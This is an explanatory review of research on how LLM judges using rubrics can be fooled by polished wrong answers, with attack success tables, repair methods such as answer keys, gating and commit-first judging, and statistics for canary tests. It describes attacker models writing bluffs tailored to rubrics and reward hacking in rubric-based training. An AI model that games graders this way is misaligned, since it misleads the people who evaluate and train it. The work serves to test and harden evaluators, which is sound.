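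The table compares rubrics from six methods, with results averaged over four datasets. Five methods derive criteria from people's choices between pairs of answers, while AgentEval starts from a description of the task. "Agreement" is Krippendorff's alpha for three judges, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. "Accuracy" is how often judges using the rubric picked the answer that people preferred.

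| Source of the rubric | Successful attacks | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 51.7% | 0.56 | 67.5% |
| AutoRule | 50.2% | 0.51 | 68.2% |
| PReMISE | 46.4% | 0.53 | 65.0% |
| CritiQ | 43.9% | 0.36 | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 33.0% | 0.58 | 68.2% |
| Auto-Rubric | 29.7% | 0.32 | 68.7% |

Accuracy and agreement, the usual measures of a good judge, don't predict how easy the judge is to fool. AutoRule and AgentEval have the same accuracy, but attacks succeeded about half the time against AutoRule and a third of the time against AgentEval. On HH-RLHF, one of the four datasets, the judges agreed almost equally well under Inverse CAI (0.805) and AgentEval (0.811), but attacks succeeded 68.7% of the time under Inverse CAI and 29.5% under AgentEval.

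It is harder to tell what makes a rubric safe, because the two safest sources have little in common. AgentEval produced four broad criteria per dataset, which applied to 82% of prompts in the one dataset where Roy and colleagues measured this. Auto-Rubric produced 20 narrow criteria, which applied to only 3%, so they are not much use even if they seldom reward a confident wrong answer.

Roy and colleagues also revised the PReMISE rubrics to resist attacks. One revision lowered the attacks' success rate from 46.4% to 36.0% with almost no loss of agreement between judges, and another lowered it to 29.9% with a larger loss of agreement.

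They describe their rates as a lower bound, since a stronger attacker might find more weaknesses. But mistakes by the third model can push the rates up as well as down. Three people reviewed a sample of 42 answers, of which the model had flagged 22 as gaming. The majority agreed with 72.7% of those flags. The model also missed some answers that the majority considered gaming, so its errors partly cancel, and the majority's total was 19. The sample is too small to correct the rates in the table.

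### Rubrics written from several perspectives

*Many Voices, One Reward* tests whether a rubric is harder to exploit if it combines several points of view. For each of 400 prompts, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, wrote one rubric as a general evaluator and another by taking five roles in turn (user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist) and pooling the criteria.

GPT-4o then attacked both rubrics and rated the quality of its own answers. This measure is indirect. A high rating is a good sign for the rubric because it suggests that the attacker couldn't satisfy the criteria without writing a decent answer. The paper concludes that rubrics written from a single perspective let low-quality answers through.

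The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment supports it only weakly. No judge scored the attack answers under the rubric, so a low rating could also mean that GPT-4o wrote a bad answer that the rubric would have caught. The instructions also told GPT-4o to spoil only what the rubric left out. A longer rubric leaves less to spoil, whatever the source of its criteria, and pooling criteria from five roles tends to make a rubric longer.

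The paper does control for length in a separate experiment on picking the better answer. On the RewardBench-2 benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B was right 43.9% of the time with criteria pooled from five attempts by the general evaluator, and 51.2% of the time with criteria from the five roles. So the roles seem to add something besides length, but the attack experiment lacks this control.

One of its examples, a request to analyse the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ, resembles the impossible lists in ImpossibleRubrics. The general evaluator's rubric gives 3 points for listing all the companies, while the combined rubric gives 3 points for recognising that this is impractical. The first rubric clearly rewards the wrong thing. However, the answer shown as passing it discusses only Apple and Amazon, so it would earn those 3 points only if the judge also misapplied the criterion.

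### Damaging answers that already have scores

*RubricRobustness* damages answers that a judge has already scored, so it needs no attacker. It reverses sentences, deletes text at random or adds irrelevant text, and measures how the score changes as the damage grows. The rubrics come from HealthBench and from WildBench, a benchmark of general requests.

The judges caught reversed statements, and their scores fell as the share of reversed sentences grew, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. They often missed padding. Irrelevant text frequently had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by even 25%. The headline results don't classify deletion as either caught or missed.

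These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a slope and the second is a threshold. If both used the same scale, a 25% drop at 35% of sentences would be a slope of about −0.7, steeper than either figure for reversal. The paper bases its claim that judges react less to padding on a fuller comparison, not on these numbers alone.

The two findings also differ in importance for a canary test. An answer padded with irrelevant text may still contain everything it did before, so a rubric that checks for required facts will give it most of the same points. That is a fault if the padding makes the answer harder to use, but a smaller one than giving marks for a falsehood. The result for reversed statements is encouraging, but a reversed sentence is a crude error. Unlike a well-written bluff, which is consistent throughout, it may contradict the sentences around it or the exact wording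 of a criterion.

The small judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* usually marked both a criterion and its opposite as unmet. A judge that does this could easily lower the score of a reversed answer without understanding the reversal.

### Which results can be compared

The four tests answer different questions, even though all of them give a bad or damaged answer to a judge or a rater.

| Test | Who wrote the rubric? | Did the attacker see it? | Who ruled the answer bad? | What does the result count? |
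|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Eleven models, one rubric per question | Yes | A model with an answer key | Rubrics under which a dishonest answer ties or wins |
| Roy and colleagues | Six methods, reusable rubrics | Yes, one criterion at a time | A model without an answer key | Attacks that score 7 or more and are judged to be gaming |
| *Many Voices, One Reward* | One small model, with or without roles | Yes | The attacking model itself | Quality of the attack answers |
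| *RubricRobustness* | The benchmarks' creators | No attacker | Nobody; the damage is assumed to make it worse | Fall in score as damage increases |

The 8% to 26% in one test and the 30% to 52% in another aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that reusable rubrics are two or three times as easy to exploit. Roy and colleagues attack a single criterion, and an answer that wrongly passes one criterion might lose many points on the other 19. Qin and colleagues attack the whole rubric, but their attacker only has to match the honest baseline, which may have a low score. The tests also use different questions, attackers and judges.

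Comparisons within a test are safer, because the researchers held most other things constant. Attacks succeeded more often against AutoRule's criteria than against AgentEval's, and more often against GPT-5.4-mini's rubrics than against Opus 5's, though a single checker made the decisions in each case.

The tests agree most clearly on the value of putting the correct answer in the rubric. No attack succeeded against the rubrics that Qin and colleagues wrote from the answer key. In the audit by Yu and colleagues, where the grader also had the correct answers, plausible wrong answers got undeserved credit on only 5.6% of criteria. The reusable rubrics, which can't include the answer, did much worse. The rates aren't comparable and the tests differ in many other ways, but in each of them a judge that had the correct answer was fairly hard to fool.

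## What should an evaluator do when a bluff scores well?

When a bluff scores well, the evaluator should find out whether the rubric or the judge is at fault before changing either. Each check takes fairly little work because it changes one thing and scores the same bluff again. Repairs have bigger drawbacks, usually because some good answers lose marks too.

### Reading the verdicts

The evaluator can start by checking the judge's verdict on each criterion. The heart attack bluff gives a risk reduction of 50 percentage points instead of 5, and a number needed to treat of 2 instead of 20. The judge is right to give it points for "states a number needed to treat", but wrong to give it points for "states that the number needed to treat is 20".

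For this comparison, an evaluator can use the overclaim fraction from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on training models with rubrics. It is the share of criteria that one judge marks as met but a stronger judge from another model family rejects. Suppose a careless judge accepts the bluff on all five criteria of Rubric B, which requires the correct figures and method, and a stronger judge rejects three. The fraction is 3/5, or 60%. Under Rubric A, which asks only for some figures and some method, both judges accept all five criteria, so the fraction is zero even though the bluff gets full marks.

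A high fraction therefore suggests a fault in the judge, and a high score with a low fraction suggests a fault in the rubric. But the stronger judge can also be wrong, so when there are only a few bluffs, it is safer to check the verdicts against the answer key.

### Changing the judge, the criterion or the evidence

The next check is to run the same rubric with a different judge, which can make a large difference. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

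If the bluff loses its points under the new judge, the old judge was probably at fault. If it keeps them, the rubric may still be sound, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* looked at 92 HealthBench verdicts that one judging model got wrong. Three LLM judges repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. A panel of judges may not help much. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models against an LLM judge's verdicts, and a strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors.

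The evaluator can also keep the judge and rewrite the criterion to state the right answer, as in the winter example. If the bluff still gets the points, the problem is with the judge. If it loses them, the new wording may be enough to fix the problem.

If a criterion can't state the answer, for example because the rubric serves many questions, the evaluator can give the judge the source or a correct answer and have it score the bluff again. On questions with one correct answer, Kumar and colleagues found that adding that answer to the background material raised the judge's balanced accuracy by another 0.051. They also found that the most precise method, where it applies, is to have a program compare the final answer with a key.

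### Asking the judge to solve the task

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. To check this, the evaluator can give the judge the question without the bluff or the rubric, and compare the judge's answers with the key.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, did this with four small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of 12 rounds, and the two with the best scores became the starting point for the next round. Half of the score came from tests available to the selection process, and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A hidden set of tests showed which programs were correct.

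One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The intervals (1, 2) and (2, 3) touch, so they become (1, 3), but (1, 2) and (3, 4) have a gap and should stay separate. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 programs in one run and 93 in the other scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program merged (1, 2) with (3, 4). The judge identified the line that caused this, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score.

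Opus 4.8 solved this task itself only once in three attempts, and its own answers contained variants of the same mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, solved it all three times. With Haiku as the judge, only 4 of 96 programs scored well but failed the hidden tests. This is one run, and a model that solves a task half the time still has a one in eight chance of solving it three times in a row. But the 12 attempts used to probe Opus on the four tasks cost about 15 pence in total, so an evaluator can afford many more.

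If the judge solves the task but still accepts the bluff, reading the bluff may have swayed it. Zhou proposes having the judge answer the question first and accept another answer only if it matches its own. Gozel calls this commit-first judging and reports that it cut the share of wrong answers accepted in Zhou's experiments to 1.2%. Telling the judge to reason step by step after seeing the answer left that share at 71.9%. Evaluators will probably have to set up commit-first judging themselves, because Gozel checked 24 relevant default configurations from eight popular evaluation frameworks and found that none used it, while nine used the step-by-step version.

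Gozel then repeated the programming runs with a judge that committed first. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run scored well but failed the hidden tests:

| Task | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the second task, commit-first judging led to worse programs than ordinary judging because the judge's own solution was wrong. It accepted malformed durations that a correct program should reject, so programs with the same fault matched it. In one run, the final programs passed an average of 66.7% of the hidden checks, the same share as the judge's own solution, yet the judge gave them an average score of 0.99. In the other run, the final programs passed 95.8%. Both runs with ordinary judging ended with fully correct programs.

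Gozel argues that asking the judge to solve the task predicts where commit-first judging is safe. The prediction held for the durations task, which neither model solved in any attempt. The result is less clear for the intervals task, which Opus solved in only one of three attempts but apparently got right when it committed to a solution in both runs. If its true success rate were one in three, it would have a one in nine chance of being correct both times. Opus may be better at the task than the three attempts showed, or commit-first judging may have worked partly by luck.

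The evidence is also narrow, because two of the four tasks showed no gap under any judge and all the judges were Claude models. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators and declares this as a competing interest. The remedy suits questions whose answers the judge can check for a match, but makes little sense for an essay. When the judge can't solve the task, it is better to put the correct answer in the rubric.

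### What each repair costs

If the rubric is at fault, there are four main repairs. The table applies them to the heart attack example, and compares the plain correct answer with the polished bluff:

| Version of the rubric | Plain correct answer | Bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric A, unrepaired | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| Criteria require the correct figures and method (Rubric B) | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Rubric B, with no points at all unless both figures are correct | 6/10 | 0/10 |
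| Rubric A, minus 3 points for confusing relative and absolute risk | 6/10 | 7/10 |
| Rubric A, minus 5 points for the same error | 6/10 | 5/10 |
| Rubric A without the criteria for method, structure and implication | 6/6 | 6/6 |

**Requiring the correct answer** is the most direct fix, but it needs a reliable answer key and can penalise good answers that differ from it. Tkachenko and colleagues had a language model compare answers with an expert's and turn the flaws it found into criteria. These criteria tended to require the expert's particular details or choices, even when other answers were equally correct.

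A strict judge can have the same effect. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the judge compared GPT-4o's answers with official ones. It wrongly passed only 0.9% of all answers but wrongly failed 10.8%, some of which were less specific than the official answer. Since people had judged 72% of the answers correct, the judge failed about 15% of the correct ones. The study has no comparison without official answers, so it doesn't show how much of the judge's strictness came from using them.

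A criterion that requires a figure encourages the person answering to make one up if the correct figure isn't available to them. Tkachenko and colleagues tell their model to drop such a criterion or reword it so that the correct behaviour also passes. For the ten-year effect of the heart attack drug, the criterion could be "says that a one-year trial does not show the ten-year effect".

**Making correctness a condition for other points** stops polish from compensating for an error. Yu and colleagues calculate

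final score = content condition × format condition × weighted score

The content condition is 0 if the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or gets only partial credit on two or more of them. Otherwise it is 1. The format condition is 0 for faults such as endless repetition. *CARE* (2026), a method for revising rubrics during training, similarly sets the score to zero if an answer violates any criterion written to prevent gaming.

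If failing any essential criterion gives an answer a score of zero, one wrong verdict can take away all of a good answer's points. If a judge wrongly fails a correct answer on 5% of essential criteria, and these errors are independent, 14% of correct answers will score zero on a rubric with three essential criteria, and 40% on a rubric with ten. In training, the algorithm also has little to learn from if nearly every answer to a difficult question scores zero. It therefore seems best to make only one or two criteria essential, and to choose ones that the judge applies reliably.

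A milder version applies the condition within one part of the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups the criteria into a few dimensions, and an answer earns a dimension's points only if it meets every criterion in it. Each dimension also has a clause naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that removes its points regardless of the rest of the answer. Good work in one dimension can still make up for failure in another. The judge also has to give one verdict on several requirements, and judges often accept an answer that meets only some of them. Collecting separate verdicts and having a program combine them avoids this.

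**Subtracting points for a specified error** keeps partial credit, but the penalty has to be large enough. In the example, a penalty of 3 still leaves the bluff ahead, because its polish earns 4. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also objects that an answer can offset deductions by adding more. A penalty also applies only to the specified error. An answer that mistook the placebo risk for the difference, and so gave a reduction of 10 percentage points, would lose nothing. And a careless judge might penalise a correct answer that mentions the 50% relative reduction to explain the difference.

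**Removing criteria that weak answers satisfy** makes the rubric shorter but doesn't add a check for correctness. In the example, it produces only a tie. Tkachenko and colleagues decide partly by comparing answers from a stronger and a weaker model:

edge = stronger model's pass rate − weaker model's pass rate

The procedure removes a criterion if its edge is below −0.10, or if a language model judges that an evasive answer could satisfy it. The first rule relies on the stronger model's answers being better. If that model bluffs more, a criterion that catches bluffing will have a negative edge, and the procedure will remove it if the edge is below −0.10.

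In one of their examples, a user asks what to do for a friend whose throat is swelling after eating peanuts. The procedure removed a criterion against stating with certainty whether this is a severe allergic reaction. That was reasonable, because the criterion penalised an urgent and useful answer. Together with the other removals, this raised the rank correlation with the physicians' rubric from 0.420 to 0.925 over eight answers. But the procedure also removed a criterion against inventing the friend's medical history, which few ordinary answers would do but a bluff might.

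### Negative probing

The evaluator may know that a rubric is missing something without knowing what. Negative probing, one part of the Rubricon system from Tkachenko and colleagues, looks for the missing criteria in four steps:

1. A language model reads the task and the rubric, and writes the weakest plausible answer that still satisfies every criterion.
2. A reviewer, also a language model, sees only the task and this answer. It lists specific defects, or none if the answer is adequate.
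3. Another call to a language model compares the defects with the rubric and turns those it doesn't cover into new criteria. It should reject or give little weight to a criterion that an answer could meet while being wrong about the main question, or fail while being right.
4. The judge applies the new criteria to sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and the system prunes the rubric as described above.

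The evaluator should keep the rubric from the reviewer, because the answer was written to satisfy it. A reviewer who had the rubric might check the same points as the judge and miss the same defects.

In one example, a user in rural Nigeria asks whether the anaesthetic lidocaine is available locally. Negative probing added three criteria, all of which remained after pruning. One calls for a warning that untrained people should not buy and inject lidocaine.

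No published experiment isolates the effect of this step. Tkachenko and colleagues report how closely rankings under their rubrics match rankings under expert rubrics after each stage. The average correlation rose from 0.362 to 0.388 when they added negative probing, the largest gain of any stage in the first round, while the average rubric grew from 24.6 to 28.3 criteria. But each stage builds on the earlier ones, and the team didn't run the full system without negative probing. A later stage might have found some of the same gaps without it.

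The measure is also of limited use for canary testing, because it concerns the ranking of ordinary answers. The instructions for step 1 favour vague and incomplete answers, and discourage obvious factual errors unless the rubric would clearly miss them. To find out whether a rubric rewards confident falsehoods, an evaluator should instead ask for an answer that makes a specific false claim. The reviewer will then need the answer key, or it may miss the falsehood as the judge did.

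### Why general instructions are not enough

A simpler idea is to tell the model that writes the rubric to reward honesty. Qin and colleagues tried this on their 45 difficult tasks by adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming. The instruction did not say that the questions were unanswerable.

| Author of the rubric | Exploited without the instruction | Exploited with it | p-value |
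|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 22% | 0.109 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 42% | 36% | 0.508 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67% | 49% | 0.039 |

All three rates fell, but only Sonnet 5's drop is statistically significant at the 5% level, and it would no longer be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. Each model wrote only one rubric per task in each condition, and Qin and colleagues tried only one wording.

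Most of the improvement came from questions with too little evidence, where the number of exploited rubrics fell from 31 to 20 across the three models. On questions with conflicting sources, it fell only from 27 to 23. Qin and colleagues didn't measure whether the new rubrics rewarded needless refusals. The instruction takes so little effort to add that it's worth including, but it doesn't replace criteria that specify what the evidence permits.

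Instructions to the judge may have similar limits. Wahi tried over six rounds to bring a judge's 1-to-5 ratings of code quality closer to reference ratings for 54 directories of code. With the original rubric, the judge matched the reference exactly on 25. Over the next four rounds, Wahi tightened the definitions, capped the scores for two kinds of memory fault and asked the judge to verify its reasoning, but the judge then matched on only 23. In the last round, Wahi kept the rubric's content the same and required the judge to write its reasons before its score. Matches rose to 28, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points.

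Wahi concludes that constraining the order of the output works better than advising the judge what to value. Asking for reasons first is sensible and takes little effort, but the evidence for the broader conclusion is weak. The best and worst rounds differ by five directories, each round was a single run, and a model calibrated on human ratings supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings. The score caps were also only instructions to the judge, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a program enforced them.

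### Testing the repaired rubric

A repaired rubric will usually pass the old test, because its author wrote the repair with the old bluff in mind. If the repair to Rubric A is "does not give an absolute risk reduction of 50 percentage points", the old bluff fails that criterion, but a new bluff that gives 10 percentage points meets it. The evaluator should keep the old bluff to confirm the repair, and test whether it generalises using new bluffs with different errors, ideally written by someone who hasn't seen the repair. It is also worth trying an adaptive attacker again, because a model trained on the repaired rubric may find the remaining gaps.

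Wahi's judge shows how misleading the old cases can be. Its instructions produced 80% agreement on the 15 directories used for tuning, but 51.9% on all 54. If the 54 included those 15, as seems likely, agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%. Part of the drop may be because people apparently rated the tuning directories and a model rated the rest.

The evaluator also needs to check that correct answers still earn their marks. Qin and colleagues checked this on rubrics that three models wrote without the added instruction for 48 answerable questions. In all 144 cases, the correct answer scored higher than both a needless refusal and a confident wrong answer. The result is reassuring, but the check is not very demanding, because their deliberately bad rubric, which rewards decisiveness, also passed a version of it.

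A harder check uses several correct answers that differ in wording, length and method. For the heart attack question, one could describe the drug as preventing a heart attack in "one patient in twenty" instead of reducing the risk by 5 percentage points. The evaluator should compare each answer's score before and after the repair, as well as the margin. If the bluff falls from 10 to 2 and this correct answer falls from 6 to 3, the margin improves from −4 to 1 even though the correct answer has lost half its marks.

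## What does a passing result show?

A pass shows that one judge, using one rubric, denied marks to certain bluffs on certain questions. Testers usually want to conclude something broader, that the rubric rewards substance. That conclusion needs four more premises:

- The bluffs resemble the wrong answers that the judge will grade in ordinary use.
- The bluffs were good enough to fool a bad rubric.
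- The judge would give the same verdicts again.
- Correct answers still score well.

A tester can at least partly check each of these conditions. But even if they all hold, a test with only a few confident wrong answers can easily miss a fault in the rubric.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester tries 10 bluffs and the rubric rewards none of them. The rubric's failure rate, meaning the share of all such bluffs that it would reward, could still be well above zero. If that rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

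(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

After 10 clean trials, the rubric may still reward one bluff in four.

Ten clean trials can miss instability. Qin and colleagues compared three rubrics by GPT-5.6-sol on each of 20 tasks, running the tasks in two blocks of 10. The attack's result changed on three tasks, all in the first block, so someone who ran only the second block could have reported perfect stability. If three of 20 tasks are unstable, a random split into two blocks of 10 will put all three in the same block about one time in five.

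The bound also applies only to questions like the ones in the test. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8's rubrics on the 25 questions with false premises, which gives an upper bound of 11% on the success rate, but about half succeeded on the questions with too little evidence.

### Several bluffs on one question

Writing 10 bluffs for one question is easier than finding 10 questions, but it gives less information. Suppose all 10 bluffs give a wrong number needed to treat for the heart attack drug. The judge will probably accept all 10 if the criterion is "states a number needed to treat" and reject all 10 if it is "states that the number needed to treat is 20". Either way, the first result nearly determines the other nine. The bluffs also share an answer key and whatever the judge knows about the subject, so the trials are not independent and the formula gives a bound that is too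 low.

Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this kind of clustering:

effective trials = total bluffs ÷ [1 + (bluffs per question − 1) × r]

Here r is the correlation between results on the same question. With 10 bluffs on each of 10 questions, the effective number is 100 if r is 0, about 18 if r is 0.5, and 10 if r is 1. The corresponding upper bounds are 3%, 15% and 26%. Testers rarely know r, so it is more cautious to count questions instead of bluffs. Extra bluffs are still worth writing if they contain different errors, because they test different criteria.

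Rubrics for the same question tend to pass or fail together. On 32 of the 45 difficult tasks in ImpossibleRubrics, attacks either succeeded against both DeepSeek V4-Flash's rubric and GPT-5.5's or failed against both. Chance alone would produce about 25 such matches, given how often each model's rubrics failed. It is evidently harder to write a safe rubric for some questions, whichever model writes it.

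### The answerable questions in ImpossibleRubrics

A rubric could pass a canary test by giving high marks only to refusals. The 48 answerable questions from Qin and colleagues guard against this. Most of them look like traps. For example, some ask for every item in a set that the documents list in full, and others ask for a precise figure that the documents contain.

Under rubrics written by Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the correct answer beat a ready-made refusal and a ready-made wrong answer in all 144 cases. This is good evidence that correct answers still score well under these models' rubrics. The upper bound on the failure rate is 2% if all 144 cases are independent and 6% if only the 48 questions are. The rubrics also ranked a confident wrong answer below a correct one every time, which may suggest that they reward substance.

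But the deliberately poor rubric that rewards decisiveness also made no errors in 36 trials on these questions, although attacks succeeded against it on 64% of the difficult tasks. Passing the check therefore doesn't show that a rubric is good. Qin and colleagues treat the check as a minimum standard that rules out only grossly defective rubrics.

The poor rubric probably passed because the task was easy. On an answerable question, the correct answer is also decisive and well cited, so this rubric doesn't penalize it. The wrong answer was decisive too, but the judge had the documents and may have scored it lower because they contradicted it. The wrong answer also wasn't tailored to the rubric. The gap between no errors and 64% can't be attributed to the attacker alone, because the difficult tasks also had different questions.

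Qin and colleagues tried a harder version, in which an attacking model read the rubric and wrote a needless refusal designed to score well. They ran it on 12 of the questions with rubrics from all three models, or 36 cases. In 11 of these, the attacker declined to argue that a settled question was open and gave the correct answer instead. That answer scored as well as the honest baseline, so the scoring rule counted each case as a rubric failure. In the other 25 cases, the attack went ahead and never succeeded.

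A tester who looked only at the totals would have reported a failure rate of 31%, even though all of those failures were errors in the test. A false pass is more dangerous for a canary test. If a model is supposed to write a bluff but writes an honest answer, a rule that counts a failure only when a dishonest answer wins will record a pass. The tester therefore needs to read the bluffs that failed as well as the ones that succeeded.

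### Making the test fail on purpose

Before trusting a pass, a tester should run the same bluffs on a rubric known to be bad and confirm that they score well there. Laboratories similarly check a chemical test on a sample known to contain the chemical.

The value of a pass depends on how often bad rubrics pass too. Suppose that half of all rubrics are bad and that every good one passes. If 90% of the bad ones also pass, then

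share of passing rubrics that are bad = 0.45 ÷ (0.50 + 0.45) = 47%

The tester started with a 50% chance that the rubric was bad, so the pass has barely changed the estimate. If only 10% of bad rubrics pass, and all good ones do, the share of passing rubrics that are bad is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 9%.

The easiest way to get a bad rubric is to damage the one under test. In the heart attack example, Rubric A is Rubric B with the correct figures and method removed from the criteria. The bluff scores 10 out of 10 under Rubric A and 2 under Rubric B. The low score under Rubric B is informative because the same bluff can score well under a worse rubric.

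Aich and colleagues have procedures for damaging a rubric by degrees. For 15 of their 60 expert rubrics, they made versions in which a quarter, half or three-quarters of the criteria depended on surface features. The simulated experts' content validity ratio fell by about 0.39 for each additional quarter, so the versions seem to get steadily worse. Other procedures delete criteria or shift weight from essential criteria to inessential ones. A tester could score the bluffs under each version. If the bluffs win only when three-quarters of the criteria are damaged, the test detects only severe faults. The damage also has to match the bluff, since deleting a criterion about dosage makes no difference to an answer whose dosage is correct.

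Deleting a criterion can also show whether it caused the bluff's low score. If the bluff scores just as low without it, the judge may be reacting to a general impression or to another criterion. This check matters most when the judge gives a single overall score, because Feuer and colleagues found that such a score may not follow from the judge's ratings on the individual criteria.

A bluff that beats one bad rubric may still be too weak to beat another, so one remedy is to use a second attacker. Claude Opus 5 exploited 16 of its own 45 rubrics for the difficult tasks. When GPT-5.5 attacked the same rubrics, it exploited 3 of the 29 that had survived and did not exploit 4 that Opus 5 had. The two attackers disagreed on 16% of the rubrics, about as often as results changed when Qin and colleagues repeated identical tests (14%), so the difference may be chance. Either way, about one in ten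 of the rubrics that passed against Opus 5 failed against GPT-5.5.

Another remedy is to ask for a bluff that is harder to reject. Negative probing, the method from Tkachenko and colleagues, requires a weak answer that still meets every criterion. If that bluff scores low, the tester should check whether it did meet the criteria. If it didn't, the model failed to write the bluff, and the low score doesn't count as a pass for the rubric.

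### Whether real wrong answers look like the bluffs

There is little published evidence on this premise. The most relevant is the small experiment by Qin and colleagues with ordinary answers, in which the rubric picked an honest answer on all 13 tasks that had one. Attackers fool the rubric much more often on the difficult tasks, so bluffs written for a rubric are probably harder for it to reject than ordinary mistakes. But with only 13 trials, the rubric's error rate on ordinary answers could still be as high as 21%.

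If a rubric resists strong bluffs, we can safely infer only that it will also resist ordinary errors of the same kind. Rubric B gives low marks to any answer with the wrong risk reduction and number needed to treat. But a real answer might get both figures right, explain the method correctly, and then advise patients taking the drug to stop their other heart medicines. Rubric B would give this dangerous answer 10 out of 10 if it was well organised, and testing more bluffs with wrong figures would not reveal the problem.

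The tester can reduce this risk by collecting wrong answers from the models that the judge will grade, sorting them by the kind of error, and checking that the bluffs include each common kind. When Roy and colleagues repair a criterion, they similarly collect answers that the judge wrongly accepted, from both ordinary data and attacks, along with answers it wrongly rejected and borderline cases. The tester needs to update the collection when a new model arrives and after a model is trained on the rubric, because that training will change the mistakes the model makes.

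### Whether the verdict would be the same again

Rerunning the judge measures only one kind of stability. Roy and colleagues also reworded rubrics without changing their meaning and compared the scores before and after. Even for AgentEval, the most stable of the six sources, the average rank correlation was only 0.70. This is a good reason to repeat the test after any change to the rubric's wording, even one that seems cosmetic. It doesn't mean that a clear bluff would win, because answers of similar quality can easily swap places.

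A different judge may also disagree, even if the first is consistent. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five judges on emotional support conversations. On a 10-point scale, the average standard deviation was 0.095 points between repeated runs of one judge and 1.439 points between judges, about 15 times as large. The first figure is low partly because it comes from only two runs at a time, which often agreed exactly. The comparison still suggests that repeated runs of one judge are a poor guide to how another judge would score.

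A model's rubrics for the same task also vary, and the repeated tests by Qin and colleagues on the 45 difficult tasks give an idea of how much:

| Author of the rubrics | New rubrics per task | Exploited, original rubric | Exploited, average of new rubrics | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 71% | 63% | 27 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 96% | 82% | 7 of 45 |
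| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 98% | 82% | 12 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 has the most tasks with mixed results, where the attack succeeded against only some of its rubrics, but this doesn't show that it is less consistent than the other two models. It has six rubrics per task and they have three, so 15 pairs of rubrics could disagree instead of 3. Its attack success rate is also further from 100%, which leaves more room for mixed results.

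The question matters as well as the rubric. If every task gave the attacker the same 63% chance against Opus 4.8, the expected share of tasks with mixed results would be

1 − 0.63^6 − 0.37^6 = 93%

or about 42 of the 45. The actual number was 27, so some tasks must be reliably easy or reliably hard for the attacker.

When a model writes a fresh rubric for each question, the tester is testing the model's ability to write rubrics, and each rubric is only one sample of that ability. If half of the model's rubrics for a task are exploitable, a single test has a 50% chance of a pass. This sampling problem doesn't affect someone who tests one rubric and then keeps using it.

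The honest baseline's score may also vary from rubric to rubric, which would change the margin even if the bluff's score stayed the same. In the first 10 tasks with GPT-5.6-sol, the baseline's score varied about three to five times as much between rubrics as when the judge rescored answers under the same rubric. With 20 tasks, the ratio fell to about two and was no longer statistically significant, so the effect is unconfirmed.

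### Criteria with no factual answer

Some criteria concern qualities such as warmth or tact, which have no answer key. Huang and colleagues tested such a rubric with five artificial responders, all Claude Sonnet 4.6 but each instructed to behave in a known way. One was told to be an ideal supporter, one to flatter the user and give advice in every turn, one to give only lists of advice, one to give facts without empathy, and one to refuse every request and refer the user to a helpline. Each had 10 conversations with a simulated user in distress, and the judge scored seven qualities from 1 to 10.

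The responder that always refused is a useful bluff for the advice restraint criterion, which covers knowing when not to give advice. A judge that checked only for the absence of advice would have scored it highly. It scored 2.0 on this criterion, while the ideal supporter scored 9.7. It also scored just 2.1 for handling safety, despite naming a helpline every time, because the rubric gives the lowest safety score to a reply that "pivots to referral so fast it reads as deflection". Huang and colleagues conclude that the rubric can distinguish warm restraint from cold deflection.

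They reached this interpretation after seeing the results. They had listed 16 predictions about how the responders would rank, and 13 came true. For the other three, they had assumed that the refusing responder would do well on restraint or safety. When it did badly, they counted this as evidence for the rubric, but they would also have counted correct predictions as evidence for it.

The refusals also got only 1.1 or 1.2 on three other qualities, so the judge might have been marking them down overall. The responder without empathy counts against this explanation. It scored 8.5 for safety but between 2.4 and 5.0 on those three qualities, so the judge wasn't just giving each responder one general mark.

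The flattering responder's result is more worrying. It was told to give advice in every turn, yet it scored 7.0 for advice restraint, compared with 2.4 for the responder that gave lists. Either it didn't always follow its instructions, or the judge was rewarding a warm tone under a criterion about advice. If the judge was rewarding tone, a confident wrong answer could pass when written warmly even if a cold version failed. The judge was also the same model as the responders, which makes the result harder to generalise.

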